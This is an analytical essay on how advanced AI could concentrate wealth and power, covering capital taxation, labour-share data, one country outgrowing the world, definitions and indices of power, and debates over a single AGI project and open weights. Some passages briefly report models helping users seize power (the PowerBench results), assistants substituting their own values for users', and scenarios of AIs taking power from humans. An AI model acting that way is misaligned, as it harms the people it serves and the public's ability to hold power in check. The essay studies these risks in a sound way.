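If nearly all income came from capital, and everyone's capital earned the same return, income would be distributed much as wealth is today. Trammell and Patel give Gini coefficients for the United States of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth, so the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income Gini coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

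They expect the real figure to be higher because people own different kinds of capital. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots. Company shares should benefit more, and in 2023 the wealthiest 1% of Americans owned 54% of the publicly traded shares held by households, while the poorer half owned 1%. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has also grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and small investors usually cannot buy into those companies.

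Small differences in returns can concentrate wealth over time. If two families start with equal fortunes, and one fortune grows by 20% a year while the other grows by 15%, the first family has 89% of their combined wealth after 50 years. In the past, people with less wealth could catch up by earning wages or starting businesses. Trammell and Patel think full automation would remove both routes. They think it would also slow or stop the catching up of poor countries, which have grown by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive.

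### Replies to Trammell and Patel

Albrecht (2026) accepts in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that AI may raise capital's share of income but argues that the share could stop rising at 60% or 70%. The share would approach 100% only if labour became worthless or if the return on capital stayed high enough to attract more investment no matter how much capital already existed.

Fast progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes equipment obsolete sooner. Suppose savers require a return of 4% a year. A machine that loses 7% of its value each year then has to earn 11% of its price each year to be worth building. Graphics processors lose about 30% a year, according to a study that Trammell and Patel cite, so they have to earn 34%. But robots that build robots could make new machines much cheaper. Albrecht's argument therefore weakens the prediction that owners of capital will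 receive everything, but not the prediction that they will receive more.

Trammell and Patel propose a global, progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. The tax would have to be global because capital can move between countries. If two countries start with equal capital and investors put all their returns into the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as the other in about a decade if capital earns 5% a year, or within a year if it earns 100%.

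Albrecht replies that as long as workers still matter to production, a tax on capital reduces investment and therefore wages. The economist Tom Holden, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026), adds that if capital is essentially the only input, taxing it slows growth permanently. For example, an economy that reinvests a 30% annual return grows nearly fourteenfold in a decade, but only about sixfold if a tax takes a third of the return and the government spends the money on consumption. Tyler Cowen, who wrote the post, would rather tax homes in good locations and luxuries such as yachts.

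Trammell and Patel accept that their tax would slow growth. The disagreement is largely about what should be equal. A tax on consumption can pay for generous support for everyone, but it lets the largest fortunes keep growing. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz sees no harm in other people owning galaxies if he has a thousand times what he has now. He takes more seriously the worry that great wealth becomes political power.

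His main objection is that the scenario assumes that humans will still own the capital and that property rights will survive. If AIs can own property and invest it better than people do, they may end up owning nearly all of it. A Gini coefficient calculated only among humans could then fall even as humanity's share of wealth shrank to almost nothing.

### What the labour share shows so far

American workers' share of income has reached record lows. It was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of about 55.6% over the decade so far, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%* (2026). This US Bureau of Labor Statistics series begins in 1947. By a different measure, workers' pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026)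 reports that 2026 is on course to be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

Corporate profits have risen over the same period. Common Dreams' *Latest Data Shows Ultra-Rich Continue to Win While Working Class Gets Crushed* (2026) reports that they exceeded 12% of American output in the second quarter of 2026, another record.

These figures fit Trammell and Patel's prediction, but they are weak evidence that AI is the cause. Labour's share has been falling since the 1970s, and the decline accelerated around 2000, long before companies used modern AI. In *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?*, McGeever (2026) attributes the decline to workers' weaker bargaining power, globalisation and technology in general. Profits in the second quarter of 2026 also included refunds of tariffs that the Supreme Court had ruled illegal.

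Economists and employers disagreed about what caused the 2025 layoffs too. In CBS News' *Corporate profits are soaring even as layoffs mount* (2025), an investment strategist blames AI for the weak demand for workers, while the head of a recruitment software company thinks businesses were correcting for overhiring during the pandemic. A national average cannot separate these causes, so researchers would need to compare firms or industries that adopted AI at different times.

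### Whether one country could produce most of the world's output

The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce more than 99% of world output. A country could gain a decisive strategic advantage this way without attacking anyone.

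If every economy grows at the same constant rate, their shares never change. But if AI and robots can do all work, an economy can turn its output into more workers, which produce more output. Davidson argues that growth could then accelerate as the economy gets larger. He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years, and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate.

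Suppose the leader produces 60 units and everyone else, trading as one bloc, produces 40. If k is 0.001, the leader initially grows at 6% a year and the others at 4%.

| Year | Leader's output | Others' output | Leader's share | Leader's yearly growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 6% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% | 15% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 60% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% | 150% |
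| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 600% |

By the last row, the leader's economy doubles in a month. Two months after that, the equation gives infinite output, so it can only apply until some physical limit slows growth.

The argument depends first on growth accelerating. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI's total cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's, and they expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade. But Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

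The leader also needs more than half of world output. If it has only a quarter, the other countries can trade with one another and outgrow it. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and suggests that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A share of 25% cannot itself rise eightfold, but an eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give a share of 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

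No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would reduce output. Davidson imagines every country's output falling to a third of its previous level. In the example above, a loss of that size in year 15 would leave the leader's share at 86%, and its output would take about three years to recover. But the losses might not be equal. If the leader lost two thirds of its output in year 0 and the others lost only a quarter, the ratio would change from 60:40 to 20:30, so the others would produce more than the leader.

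Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection, because followers can copy what the leader had to discover. If copying let the others grow as fast as the leader from year 10 on, the leader's share would stay at 69%. To prevent copying, the leader's government would have to stop its companies from selling AI services and advanced machines abroad, which would reduce its income in the short term.

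Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American AI might direct German workers in German factories as they build the first advanced robots. The robots would be in Germany and the output would count as German, even if an American company received most of the profit. Davidson therefore thinks a country could outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks the most likely case is a group of allies extending today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries.

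Such a group might not stay together. If 51 of 100 equal members can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25, and members who foresee this may refuse to join. A single country faces less of this risk, because its government can stop part of the economy from breaking away.

Even a successful leader might lose its position once it reached the limits of technology and other countries caught up. It could prevent that by claiming resources in space while it was ahead, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop it, though they would have strong reasons to try.

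Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world, which he thinks is unlikely but surprisingly plausible. The company would need a monopoly on frontier AI and then more physical capital than everyone else, who have about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson first estimated that capital would take about a year to double after AGI. At that pace, the company would need almost nine years, during which rivals could catch up and governments intervene. He later found faster doubling more plausible, because the company might already have AI well beyond AGI when it started to build.

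## Power over people: definitions and a proposed index

Power over people is a separate axis of concentration from wealth and control of AI systems. Both give their holder ways to influence people, but how much power they give depends on what those people can do in return. For example, a company that owned most of the world's capital might still have to obey a court.

Someone can control AI without having much power over people, or the reverse. A company that uses ten million copies of its best model to design batteries controls a lot of AI but may have little power over anyone except its employees. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department did not run Fable 5 or give it tasks, but it had the final say over access to the model because it had power over Anthropic.

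### Weber's definition of power

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, defined power as the probability that one person in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance", whatever the basis for that probability. The basis might be weapons, money, charm or skill in argument.

Since almost anything can give someone power in this sense, Weber also defined a narrower idea, *imperative control*, as the probability that a given group will obey a specific command. A big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has imperative control only if it can also expect them to obey its orders, whatever they are. Similarly, if an AI company without competitors doubled its prices, most customers would pay, but they would ignore an instruction to fire their accountants. Weber thought the boundary between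 power and imperative control was gradual, with many steps between owing money and debt slavery.

Weber also observed that anyone who commands a large number of people normally needs a staff to carry out the commands. A staff that obeys only for money is unreliable, so rulers also try to make people believe that their rule is legitimate. AI systems might replace the staff, so control of AI could become power over people.

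Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes this argument with numbers. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders of projects this large have to persuade their workers that the project is at least acceptable, but they would not have to persuade AI workers trained to obey. Small groups have sometimes seized governments without AI, as when 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. But such coups succeed only if the rest of the army decides not to intervene.

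AI workers might refuse too. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 American and Chinese models. The models refused 3.1% of requests from users who wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5% from users who wanted to make someone else lose power, and 23.6% from users who wanted to take someone else's power for themselves. When the user wanted to take power from a whole society, they refused 41.3% of requests, so they gave at least some help in more than half of these cases. The requests did not specify any means, and the researchers had switched off the models' reasoning, so this is weak evidence of how a model would respond to an order to support a coup. But it suggests that nobody should count on current models to refuse as a disloyal official might.

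### Stead and Hobbs' three conditions

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), the AI governance researchers Stead and Hobbs adapt Weber's definition of power to mean an actor's ability to "secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others". This is broader than Weber's definition because the word "including" extends it to outcomes that nobody resists. A laboratory that learns to cure a disease gains power in this sense, although nobody else loses any.

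That is one reason their definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration needs more than a powerful actor. It has three conditions:

1. AI enables a single actor or small group to acquire power, which may be economic, political, military or *epistemic* (power over what people know and believe).
2. The actor uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people.
3. The disempowerment becomes entrenched, in an order that sustains itself and that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse.

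The first condition does not require unequal access to AI. Even if everyone can use the same model, a government with a large security service may gain more from it than its citizens do. Unequal access is the more obvious route. A developer could gain better access than others either slowly, or through an intelligence explosion, or at once by hacking its rivals' systems. Stead and Hobbs also point to hardware, stating that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI compute. This figure seems too high, since Epoch AI estimated that these three companies and Oracle together owned about 61% at the end of 2025.

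People can lose power in several ways under the second condition. A leader might use AI for a coup or mass surveillance, or a company might control systems that governments cannot do without. A country might gain a decisive strategic advantage over its rivals' armed forces. Whoever controls the AI systems that people rely on for information could also keep those people from learning what is happening.

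Entrenchment, the third condition, depends on removing what has ended concentrations of power in the past. Rulers have needed generals and senior officials, who could overthrow them, and ordinary people as workers and soldiers. AI could make both groups unnecessary. Rival countries have challenged dominant ones, but a self-reinforcing lead in AI might leave rivals permanently behind. AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's values after the dictator dies. A society might also come to depend on an AI system so completely that it could not switch the system off.

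### Cases that meet only two conditions

Suppose an alliance of generals wins a world war with ordinary weapons, abolishes elections and stays in power for centuries with the help of informers and hereditary castes. Most people have lost their power and cannot regain it, but AI played no part, so the case does not meet the first condition. The definition excludes it because it describes a risk from AI, not because the outcome is any better. It is harder to classify generals who win without AI and later automate the police so that nobody can overthrow them. A strict reading excludes them too, because they gained power without AI, though one could argue that they acquired power they would otherwise have lost.

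For a case without disempowerment, suppose a foundation uses AI to develop cheap fusion power and builds plants that no rival can ever match. Its unchangeable charter requires it to sell electricity to everyone at cost. The foundation's position is permanent, but it does not use its power against anyone, so the second condition fails. A critic might reply that people who depend on a single supplier have already lost some power, however well it treats them.

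Strictly speaking, a case can meet the third condition only if it meets the second, because the disempowerment itself must become entrenched. The fusion example works only if entrenchment can also mean that an actor's own position becomes permanent. Stead and Hobbs seem to allow this when they write about actors embedding their power.

Suppose a group of officials uses military AI to seize the governments of countries with most of the world's population. The factories still need human workers, and after three years a general strike forces the officials out. AI gave the group its power and most people lost theirs, but the third condition fails, so the definition excludes this case even if the officials killed millions of people in those three years.

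The third condition is also the hardest to check, because nobody can know in the first year whether a strike will succeed in the third year. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the related point that concentration alone does not establish that people have lost power permanently. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why the available ways of correcting the situation would fail.

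Oil states provide some evidence about one such explanation, that governments will stop listening to people whose work they no longer need. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar says oil provides roughly 30% of state revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Of these, only Norway is a democracy. Its democracy may have survived because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, in which case today's democracies might survive automation too. Or it may have survived only because Norway depends less on oil, in which case they might not, since Hadshar expects nearly all revenue to come from AI eventually. A comparison of so few countries cannot settle which reason is right.

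The second condition doesn't specify which population the majority is drawn from. Stead and Hobbs write elsewhere of "global disempowerment", which suggests a majority of the world's population. A dictator who permanently rules a country of 100 million people has disempowered nearly all of them, but they are only about 1% of humanity.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses "disempowerment" in a different sense, to describe what happens in single conversations with AI assistants, for instance when an assistant substitutes its own values for the user's. A person who submits a public comment that reflects the assistant's values counts as disempowered, even though they could still have written a different one. Such cases could be very common without giving any small group more power, so their frequency does not measure concentration.

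### The 80,000 Hours profile and Hadshar's distinctions

The 80,000 Hours profile uses a different test, which is whether a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. The test does not require entrenchment, although Hadshar thinks such a situation would probably be hard to reverse. The officials who rule for three years would count while they were in charge, if they made all the important decisions.

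The test is stricter in another respect. A successful coup does not meet it by itself, because no institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today. A coup could still be a step towards that level of concentration, or the last step if power was already concentrated.

The profile sometimes describes people who *make* all the important decisions, and sometimes people who have the *power* to make them. A company that could overrule every government but never did would meet only the second description.

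The profile describes three routes to extreme concentration: power grabs, economic forces that make a few people rich enough to bypass existing institutions, and interference with other people's ability to understand events and organise. In her 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar describes a scenario without a coup, in which the United States still holds elections but political parties choose their candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by large technology companies. Nobody has a job, and people vote for whoever offers the best state benefits. Few object because they are getting richer. A small group decides the country's foreign policy and investments and shapes what people believe. Checking only whether people can vote and have enough money would miss this concentration of power.

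Hadshar also distinguishes deliberate power-seeking from *emergent* processes, in which power becomes concentrated without anyone planning it. She considers this distinction more important than whether the change is sudden or gradual, and either kind can happen at either speed. A president who weakens the courts a little every year is seizing power deliberately but gradually. If companies competing for attention released extremely persuasive AI, most people might within months lose their ability to judge what is true, although no company wanted that. Most real cases would probably involve both deliberate and emergent processes. For example, automation might make a few people very rich without any plan, and they might then use the money to take over a government.

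Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile leaves out power held by AIs, partly because some dynamics are specific to human actors, though she does not think human and AI power can be cleanly separated. Her topic overlaps with *gradual disempowerment*, in which humans slowly lose influence as AI replaces them. That process can end with no human in charge, whereas under the profile's definition some humans always hold power.

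If AIs took power from humans, a single AI might hold all of it, or millions of AIs with different goals might share it. In the second case, every human would have lost power, but a concentration index calculated across all actors could be lower than today's, because the index does not depend on who holds which share.

Some writers do count AI as an actor. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) treats it as a fourth centre of power beside the state, enterprises and the people. It describes AI's power as most visible at present in what people accept as fact and how they interpret those facts.

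| Case | Stead and Hobbs | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Generals rule the world permanently without AI | No | No, since the profile covers only concentration that AI enables |
| An official uses AI to seize one country permanently | Only if "majority" means that country's people | No, unless that country decides everything important |
| A few people use AI to decide everything important for three years | No | Yes, while it lasts |
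| Elections continue, but a few people permanently use AI to decide everything important | Yes | Yes |
| Automation leaves a few owners permanently in charge, though nobody sought power | Unclear, because the actor has to use its power to disempower others | Yes |
| AIs take all power from humans | Unclear, because the definition does not specify whether an AI can be an actor | No |

### The AI Power Disparity Index

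Both definitions describe an extreme outcome, so they don't help much in judging whether power is slightly more concentrated this year than last. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes an index to track such changes. It would cover at least four groups: academia, civil society (the general public and the organisations that represent it), the technology sector and governments. AI systems are not among them, because the index concerns the people who shape AI.

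The index treats power as a relation between two actors, an approach that goes back to Weber through the political scientist Robert Dahl. For Dahl, A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B otherwise would not. Kim and colleagues would describe each such relation along six dimensions. The Commerce Department's power over Anthropic in June 2026 can serve as an illustration:

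| Dimension | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bases | The resources A can draw on | Legal authority over exports |
| Means | How A uses them | A letter that required a licence |
| Scope | Which of B's actions A can affect | Whether Anthropic offered Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Degree | How much A changes the probability of each action | Large, since Anthropic had earlier refused to withdraw Fable 5 |
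| Cost to A | What it costs A to influence B | A lawsuit and questions from Congress |
| Cost to B | What it costs B to comply | Almost three weeks without sales of Fable 5 |

The last dimension needs more work because the paper's text describes it as B's cost of complying, while a diagram shows B's cost of refusing. These can differ greatly. For example, complying with an order may cost a company a few million dollars, while refusing may send its directors to prison.

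Four groups have 12 relations, because A's power over B is separate from B's power over A. With six dimensions for each relation, the index would need 72 entries for every date. Dividing the technology sector into ten companies would raise that to 936. The extra detail could be worth the effort, because an index that treated each group as a single actor might hardly change if one company bought the other nine or one official took control of a whole government.

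Each entry also needs an *indicator*, something that researchers can count or rate. For example, Kim and colleagues mention the number of press releases an actor issues as a sign of its means of influencing the political agenda. They accept that this indicator is imperfect, since journalists may ignore the releases.

The proposal leaves the choice of indicators to a panel of experts from all four groups, using the *Delphi method*. The experts answer questions anonymously, read a summary of everyone's answers, and answer again until their views stop changing. Anonymity is meant to keep a prominent participant, such as a technology executive, from dominating the others, but it does not remove the conflict of interest of people helping to design a measure of their own group's power.

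The index is still only a proposal. Kim and colleagues follow a ten-step handbook for building indices, and their paper covers the first step, the theoretical framework, and contains no scores. They conclude from known trends, such as growing private investment and cheaper hardware, that the technology sector is gaining power over the other groups, but they have not yet tested this conclusion with the index.

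### How the weights can decide the ranking

To turn several indicators into one score, an index usually multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

Each x is an actor's value on one indicator, and the weights w add up to 1. Suppose an index has only two indicators, resources and legal authority, each on a scale from 0 to 100. A company scores 90 on resources and 30 on legal authority, while a government scores 40 and 70.

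| Weight on resources | Weight on legal authority | Company | Government | More powerful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60 | 55 | Company |
| 40% | 60% | 54 | 58 | Government |

The ranking reverses although neither actor has changed. The company comes first whenever resources have a weight above 44%. Only an actor that is ahead on every indicator comes first whatever the weights.

The effect of equal weights depends on how the designers divide up the indicators, so equal weighting is not neutral. If they replaced "resources" with money, data and computing power, and weighted all four indicators equally, resources would account for 75% of the score instead of 50%. The result also depends on the scale. Many indices rescale each indicator so that the highest actor gets 100 and the lowest gets 0. In this example, the company would score 100 and 0, the government would score 0 and 100,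 and equal weights would produce a tie.

Adding up indicators also lets a high value on one make up for a low value on another. If resources are weighted at 40% and legal authority at 60%, 1.5 extra points for resources offset the loss of one point for legal authority. But in practice, more resources don't always make up for a lack of legal authority. For example, Anthropic could not have kept Fable 5 available in June 2026 by buying more chips.

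All composite indices have this difficulty. In *Step 5*, a set of training slides from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Kovacic calls the effect of weights on scores and ranks the "index problem" and notes that no weighting scheme suits every case. Designers can use equal weights, derive them statistically from the data, or ask experts, who may disagree. Statistical methods can show which indicators vary together, but they cannot determine how much computing power should count as equal to a given amount of legal authority.

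Kim and colleagues consider it futile to look for one number that captures an actor's power over everyone else, and warn that the dimensions of power may not be comparable. As a partial answer, they would publish a profile of each actor, separate figures for each relation, and a written report explaining them. Readers could then see that the company has more resources and the government more legal authority without accepting anyone's weighting of the two.

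They have not ruled out adding up the figures, but they have not proposed any weights. Their handbook includes a later step for testing how much the results depend on such choices. If the experts publish a total, they could also report the range of weights over which the ranking holds. In the example above, a reader who knew that the company comes first only if resources are weighted above 44% could judge whether such a weight was reasonable.

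## Telling disputes about words from disputes about facts, and proposals for clearer terms

Two analysts could accept every score for that company and government and still disagree about which is more powerful, because one weights resources at 50% and the other at 40%. Explaining their weights will settle the dispute if they only mean different things by "powerful", but not if the weights reflect different beliefs about who would win a conflict, which is a question of fact.

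Disputes about concentration can be equally confusing. In Barnett's example, one person calls AI highly concentrated because a few firms dominate its development, and another calls it highly decentralised because billions of people control how they use it. Both could be right, even though they seem to contradict each other.

### Chalmers' test

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. He borrows an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, beside it and behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the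 squirrel were, so the argument should end once someone distinguishes the two meanings.

Most words are harder to define than "go round". Chalmers therefore proposes a *method of elimination*, which doesn't require a definition:

1. Ban the disputed word and its synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the two sides still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute.
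3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute is at least partly about something other than words. If there isn't, it is probably wholly verbal.

A sentence is part of the original dispute if agreeing on whether it is true would lead reasonable people to agree on the original question, and not merely by settling what a word means. For example, people who argue about whether Pluto is a planet may also disagree about whether astronomers should respect tradition. That disagreement is not part of the dispute about Pluto, because resolving it would only help settle what "planet" means.

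People can disagree about whether AI is concentrated because they define the word differently or because they disagree about the facts. When a word has two known definitions, people can replace it with two new terms. Barnett's two speakers could use "concentrated₁" to mean that few organisations develop the best models, and "concentrated₂" to mean that few people decide what AI does. They might then agree that AI is concentrated₁ but not concentrated₂, which would end the dispute. But if one of them added that the developers could cut off all their users without ruining themselves, and the other denied it, they would disagree about who has the final say over AI, and evidence could settle that.

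The method can also expose false agreement. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that AI can't be left in the hands of "oligarchs". Aaron Day (2026), in *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup*, a polemic in favour of open models, objects both to companies that only rent out their models and to a government that wants an "off switch". Both could sign a statement against concentrated AI, but the nationalisation Ackerman calls for would give control of AI to the government, which Day distrusts.

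Chalmers allows one exception. If a language had only one moral word, "good", people who banned it could no longer state a real moral dispute. The exception doesn't apply to "concentrated", because English has plenty of other words for describing firms, shares and orders.

The choice of words sometimes matters in itself. A court may have to decide what counts as murder, and people's attitude to an act may depend on whether they call it torture. Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, notes that calling a philosophical dispute "merely verbal" seems to imply that people should declare it over. It would usually be a mistake to declare disputes about AI concentration over, because most of them are only partly verbal.

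### Whether the West should have a single AGI project

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI, according to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. The same year, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project* that the leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge under US government leadership. He argued that a startup could not protect such important work from foreign spies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes a similar case for deeper government involvement, and says the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory.

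The main argument against merging is that it would concentrate power. For this reason, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's best guess in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is that a merger would do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain. A single project would have more resources than any of its predecessors, closer ties to the US government, no Western rival to expose its misconduct, and less reason to sell its best systems to the public. An article in Lawfare also warns that secretive, centralised development would concentrate power.

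How much a merger concentrates AI development depends on whether we count projects or countries. Suppose five American projects each have 16% of the world's capacity to train frontier models, and two Chinese projects each have 10%.

| Situation | HHI by project | HHI by country |
|---|---|---|
| No merger | 1,480 | 6,800 |
| The American projects merge | 6,600 | 6,800 |
| They merge, and delays let the two Chinese projects reach 20% each | 4,400 | 5,200 |

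The merger more than quadruples concentration by project without changing concentration by country. If it also slows the Americans down, concentration by country falls even as concentration by project rises. A footnote to *Should there be just one western AGI project*, the forum version of the post, mentions that a merger that slowed the United States down could reduce the concentration of power if the country would otherwise dominate China. Hadshar and Davidson give this possibility little weight because it depends on several uncertain conditions.

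Suppose a supporter of merging five AI projects into one says the merger would not concentrate AI, because the American share would stay the same, and an opponent says it would, because there would be fewer projects. If they avoid the word "concentrate", they can agree on both facts. An international project would cause the same confusion. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers one run jointly by several governments, which would be a single developer backed by many countries.

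Part of the discussion below the forum post was also about words. A critic argued that very strict regulation is effectively centralisation, because a central body decides who can train which models, when and how. A co-author replied that they had used "centralised" to mean that only one project does pretraining. The two policies can be compared without that word: a single project, or several projects that need a regulator's approval for each large training run. Calling the second policy centralised would not change its effects.

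The disagreement about what regulation would do is factual, and it has become more pressing. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that on 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested giving the government authority to block the training or release of models. He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Such rules might centralise AI development under the critic's definition but would not under the author's.

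David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture" because large laboratories can absorb its fixed costs and startups can't. For example, compliance costs of $20 million a year would take 0.2% of a $10 billion budget but 40% of a $50 million one. Rules that allow any number of developers could therefore leave only a few, depending on the actual costs and on which models the rules cover.

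The critic's main argument for having fewer projects is also factual. The critic compares building an AGI to drawing from an urn of aligned and misaligned AIs. More projects mean more draws, and the critic thinks one misaligned AI would do more harm than an aligned one could prevent, because attack is easier than defence. The author replied that a single responsible project could also help everyone, for example by finding a reliable way to align AI and sharing it.

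Suppose each project has a 40% chance of building an aligned AGI, independently of the others. With five projects, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds and a 99% chance that at least one fails. Five projects are much better than one if a single success is enough to protect the world, but much worse if a single failure is enough to destroy it. The author thought that the benefits of a single success would outweigh the risk from a single failure for the next few years, but that this could reverse once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. The author later guessed that two projects are probably better than either one or six.

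They also disagree about theft. In the critic's invented example, a spy has a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model. If there are three projects and a 33% chance of success against each, the chance of at least one theft is 70%. Forethought accepts that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, but expects rivals to try harder to steal from it. It also suggests that the government could provide or require strong security at several companies. A single project's effect on the race with China is also unclear. Pooling American computing power could increase the American lead and make it safer to slow down, but China might respond by pooling its own.

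Even complete agreement about these facts would leave a moral question that no definition of "centralised" can settle. Suppose a merger would reduce the chance that AI takes over the world from 10% to 8%, but increase the chance of a permanent human dictatorship from 3% to 6%. Someone who considers the two outcomes equally bad should oppose the merger, because the total risk rises from 13% to 14%. Someone who considers the dictatorship half as bad as an AI takeover should support the merger, because the weighted total falls from 11.5 to 11.

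The number of projects may matter less than how people run them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features for a project under direct US government control. Forethought suggests a single project that does only pretraining and safety testing, then shares nearly state-of-the-art models with many companies, which adapt them and sell access, so that only development is concentrated. But these limits would be a matter of policy, as Forethought acknowledges. A company facing competitors has to sell good products to survive, whereas a powerful single project might ignore rules it no longer liked.

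### Whether releasing open-weight models distributes AI

Day argues that someone who owns a model neither pays rent to a closed AI company nor gives the government an off switch. Critics point out that releasing a model's weights opens the model layer of the industry but doesn't give anyone a data centre. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* traces a ChatGPT request through several layers: the application, the model GPT-4, Microsoft's cloud, and chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes.

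"Openness" is ambiguous too. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) uses the term for AI firms' claims about openness, "open source" and free provision. A free chatbot could count as open in this sense even if only its developer can run the model.

Chalmers' method replaces "releasing weights distributes AI" with several narrower claims:

| Claim | Answer |
|---|---|
| More organisations can run and modify the model without permission | Yes, if they have suitable hardware |
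| More organisations can train frontier models | Not directly, though they can study the model and build on it |
| Users no longer pay rent | They need not pay the developer, but most would still pay a host or buy hardware |
| No government can withdraw the model everywhere | Yes, once people in enough countries have copies |

Day and his critics could accept all four answers. If they did, any remaining argument about whether a release "really" distributes AI would be about what the words mean.

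A single model release can be much more concentrated at one layer than at another. Suppose 100 independent hosts each serve 1% of an open-weight model's users. The HHI by host is 100. But if 90 of the hosts rent their chips equally from three cloud companies, and the other ten own theirs, the HHI by chip owner is 2,710. A supporter of open models who counts hosts and a critic who counts cloud companies would both be right about concentration at the layer they measured.

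One of the remaining factual questions is whether developers will keep releasing their weights. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* argues that today's dominant internet companies championed open networks while they were growing, closed their own systems once they were dominant, and are now bringing the same strategy to AI. If developers stopped releasing weights, existing copies would survive, but people who depend on them would fall further behind each year unless someone else released better models. The fairly steady lag of open-weight models is some evidence that this hasn't happened yet, but it can't show what developers would do if secrecy became more profitable during takeoff.

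Another factual question is how much a release helps rival developers. Forethought suggests more limited sharing, in which the leading project must sell other AGI projects the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. If frontier effective compute grows about 11-fold a year, as Fogelson and colleagues estimate, a tenfold difference is a little under a year of progress. The policy could therefore spread development among a few rivals without letting the public download anything. It would help rivals less if the leader's advantage came from secret training methods, since buyers would get the weights but not necessarily the methods.

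People who agree on all of this may still disagree about whether releasing a model is right. Safety advocates worry that users can remove the safeguards from models they download. If ten million people can run a model and one in a million would use it for an attack, there are ten potential attackers. How many would succeed is a factual question, but how much risk to accept in exchange for independence from companies and governments is a moral one, and people's answers could depend on how much they value that independence.

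### Better names, dates and definitions

Barnett's proposal to name the dimension would have resolved his own example, and it removes much of the confusion about open weights. It helps less in the dispute over a single Western project, where both sides are already talking about development. Their figures differ because one side counts projects and the other counts countries, so they also need to name the actors they are counting.

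Discussions of takeoff speed had similar problems. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reports that some people who argued for a "slow" or "fast" takeoff meant, when asked, something quite different from what its author had expected. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* recommends "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", partly because policymakers are likely to think that "slow" means there is plenty of time. These terms prevent that mistake, but "smooth" still doesn't specify what changes smoothly, just as "distributed" doesn't specify what people share.

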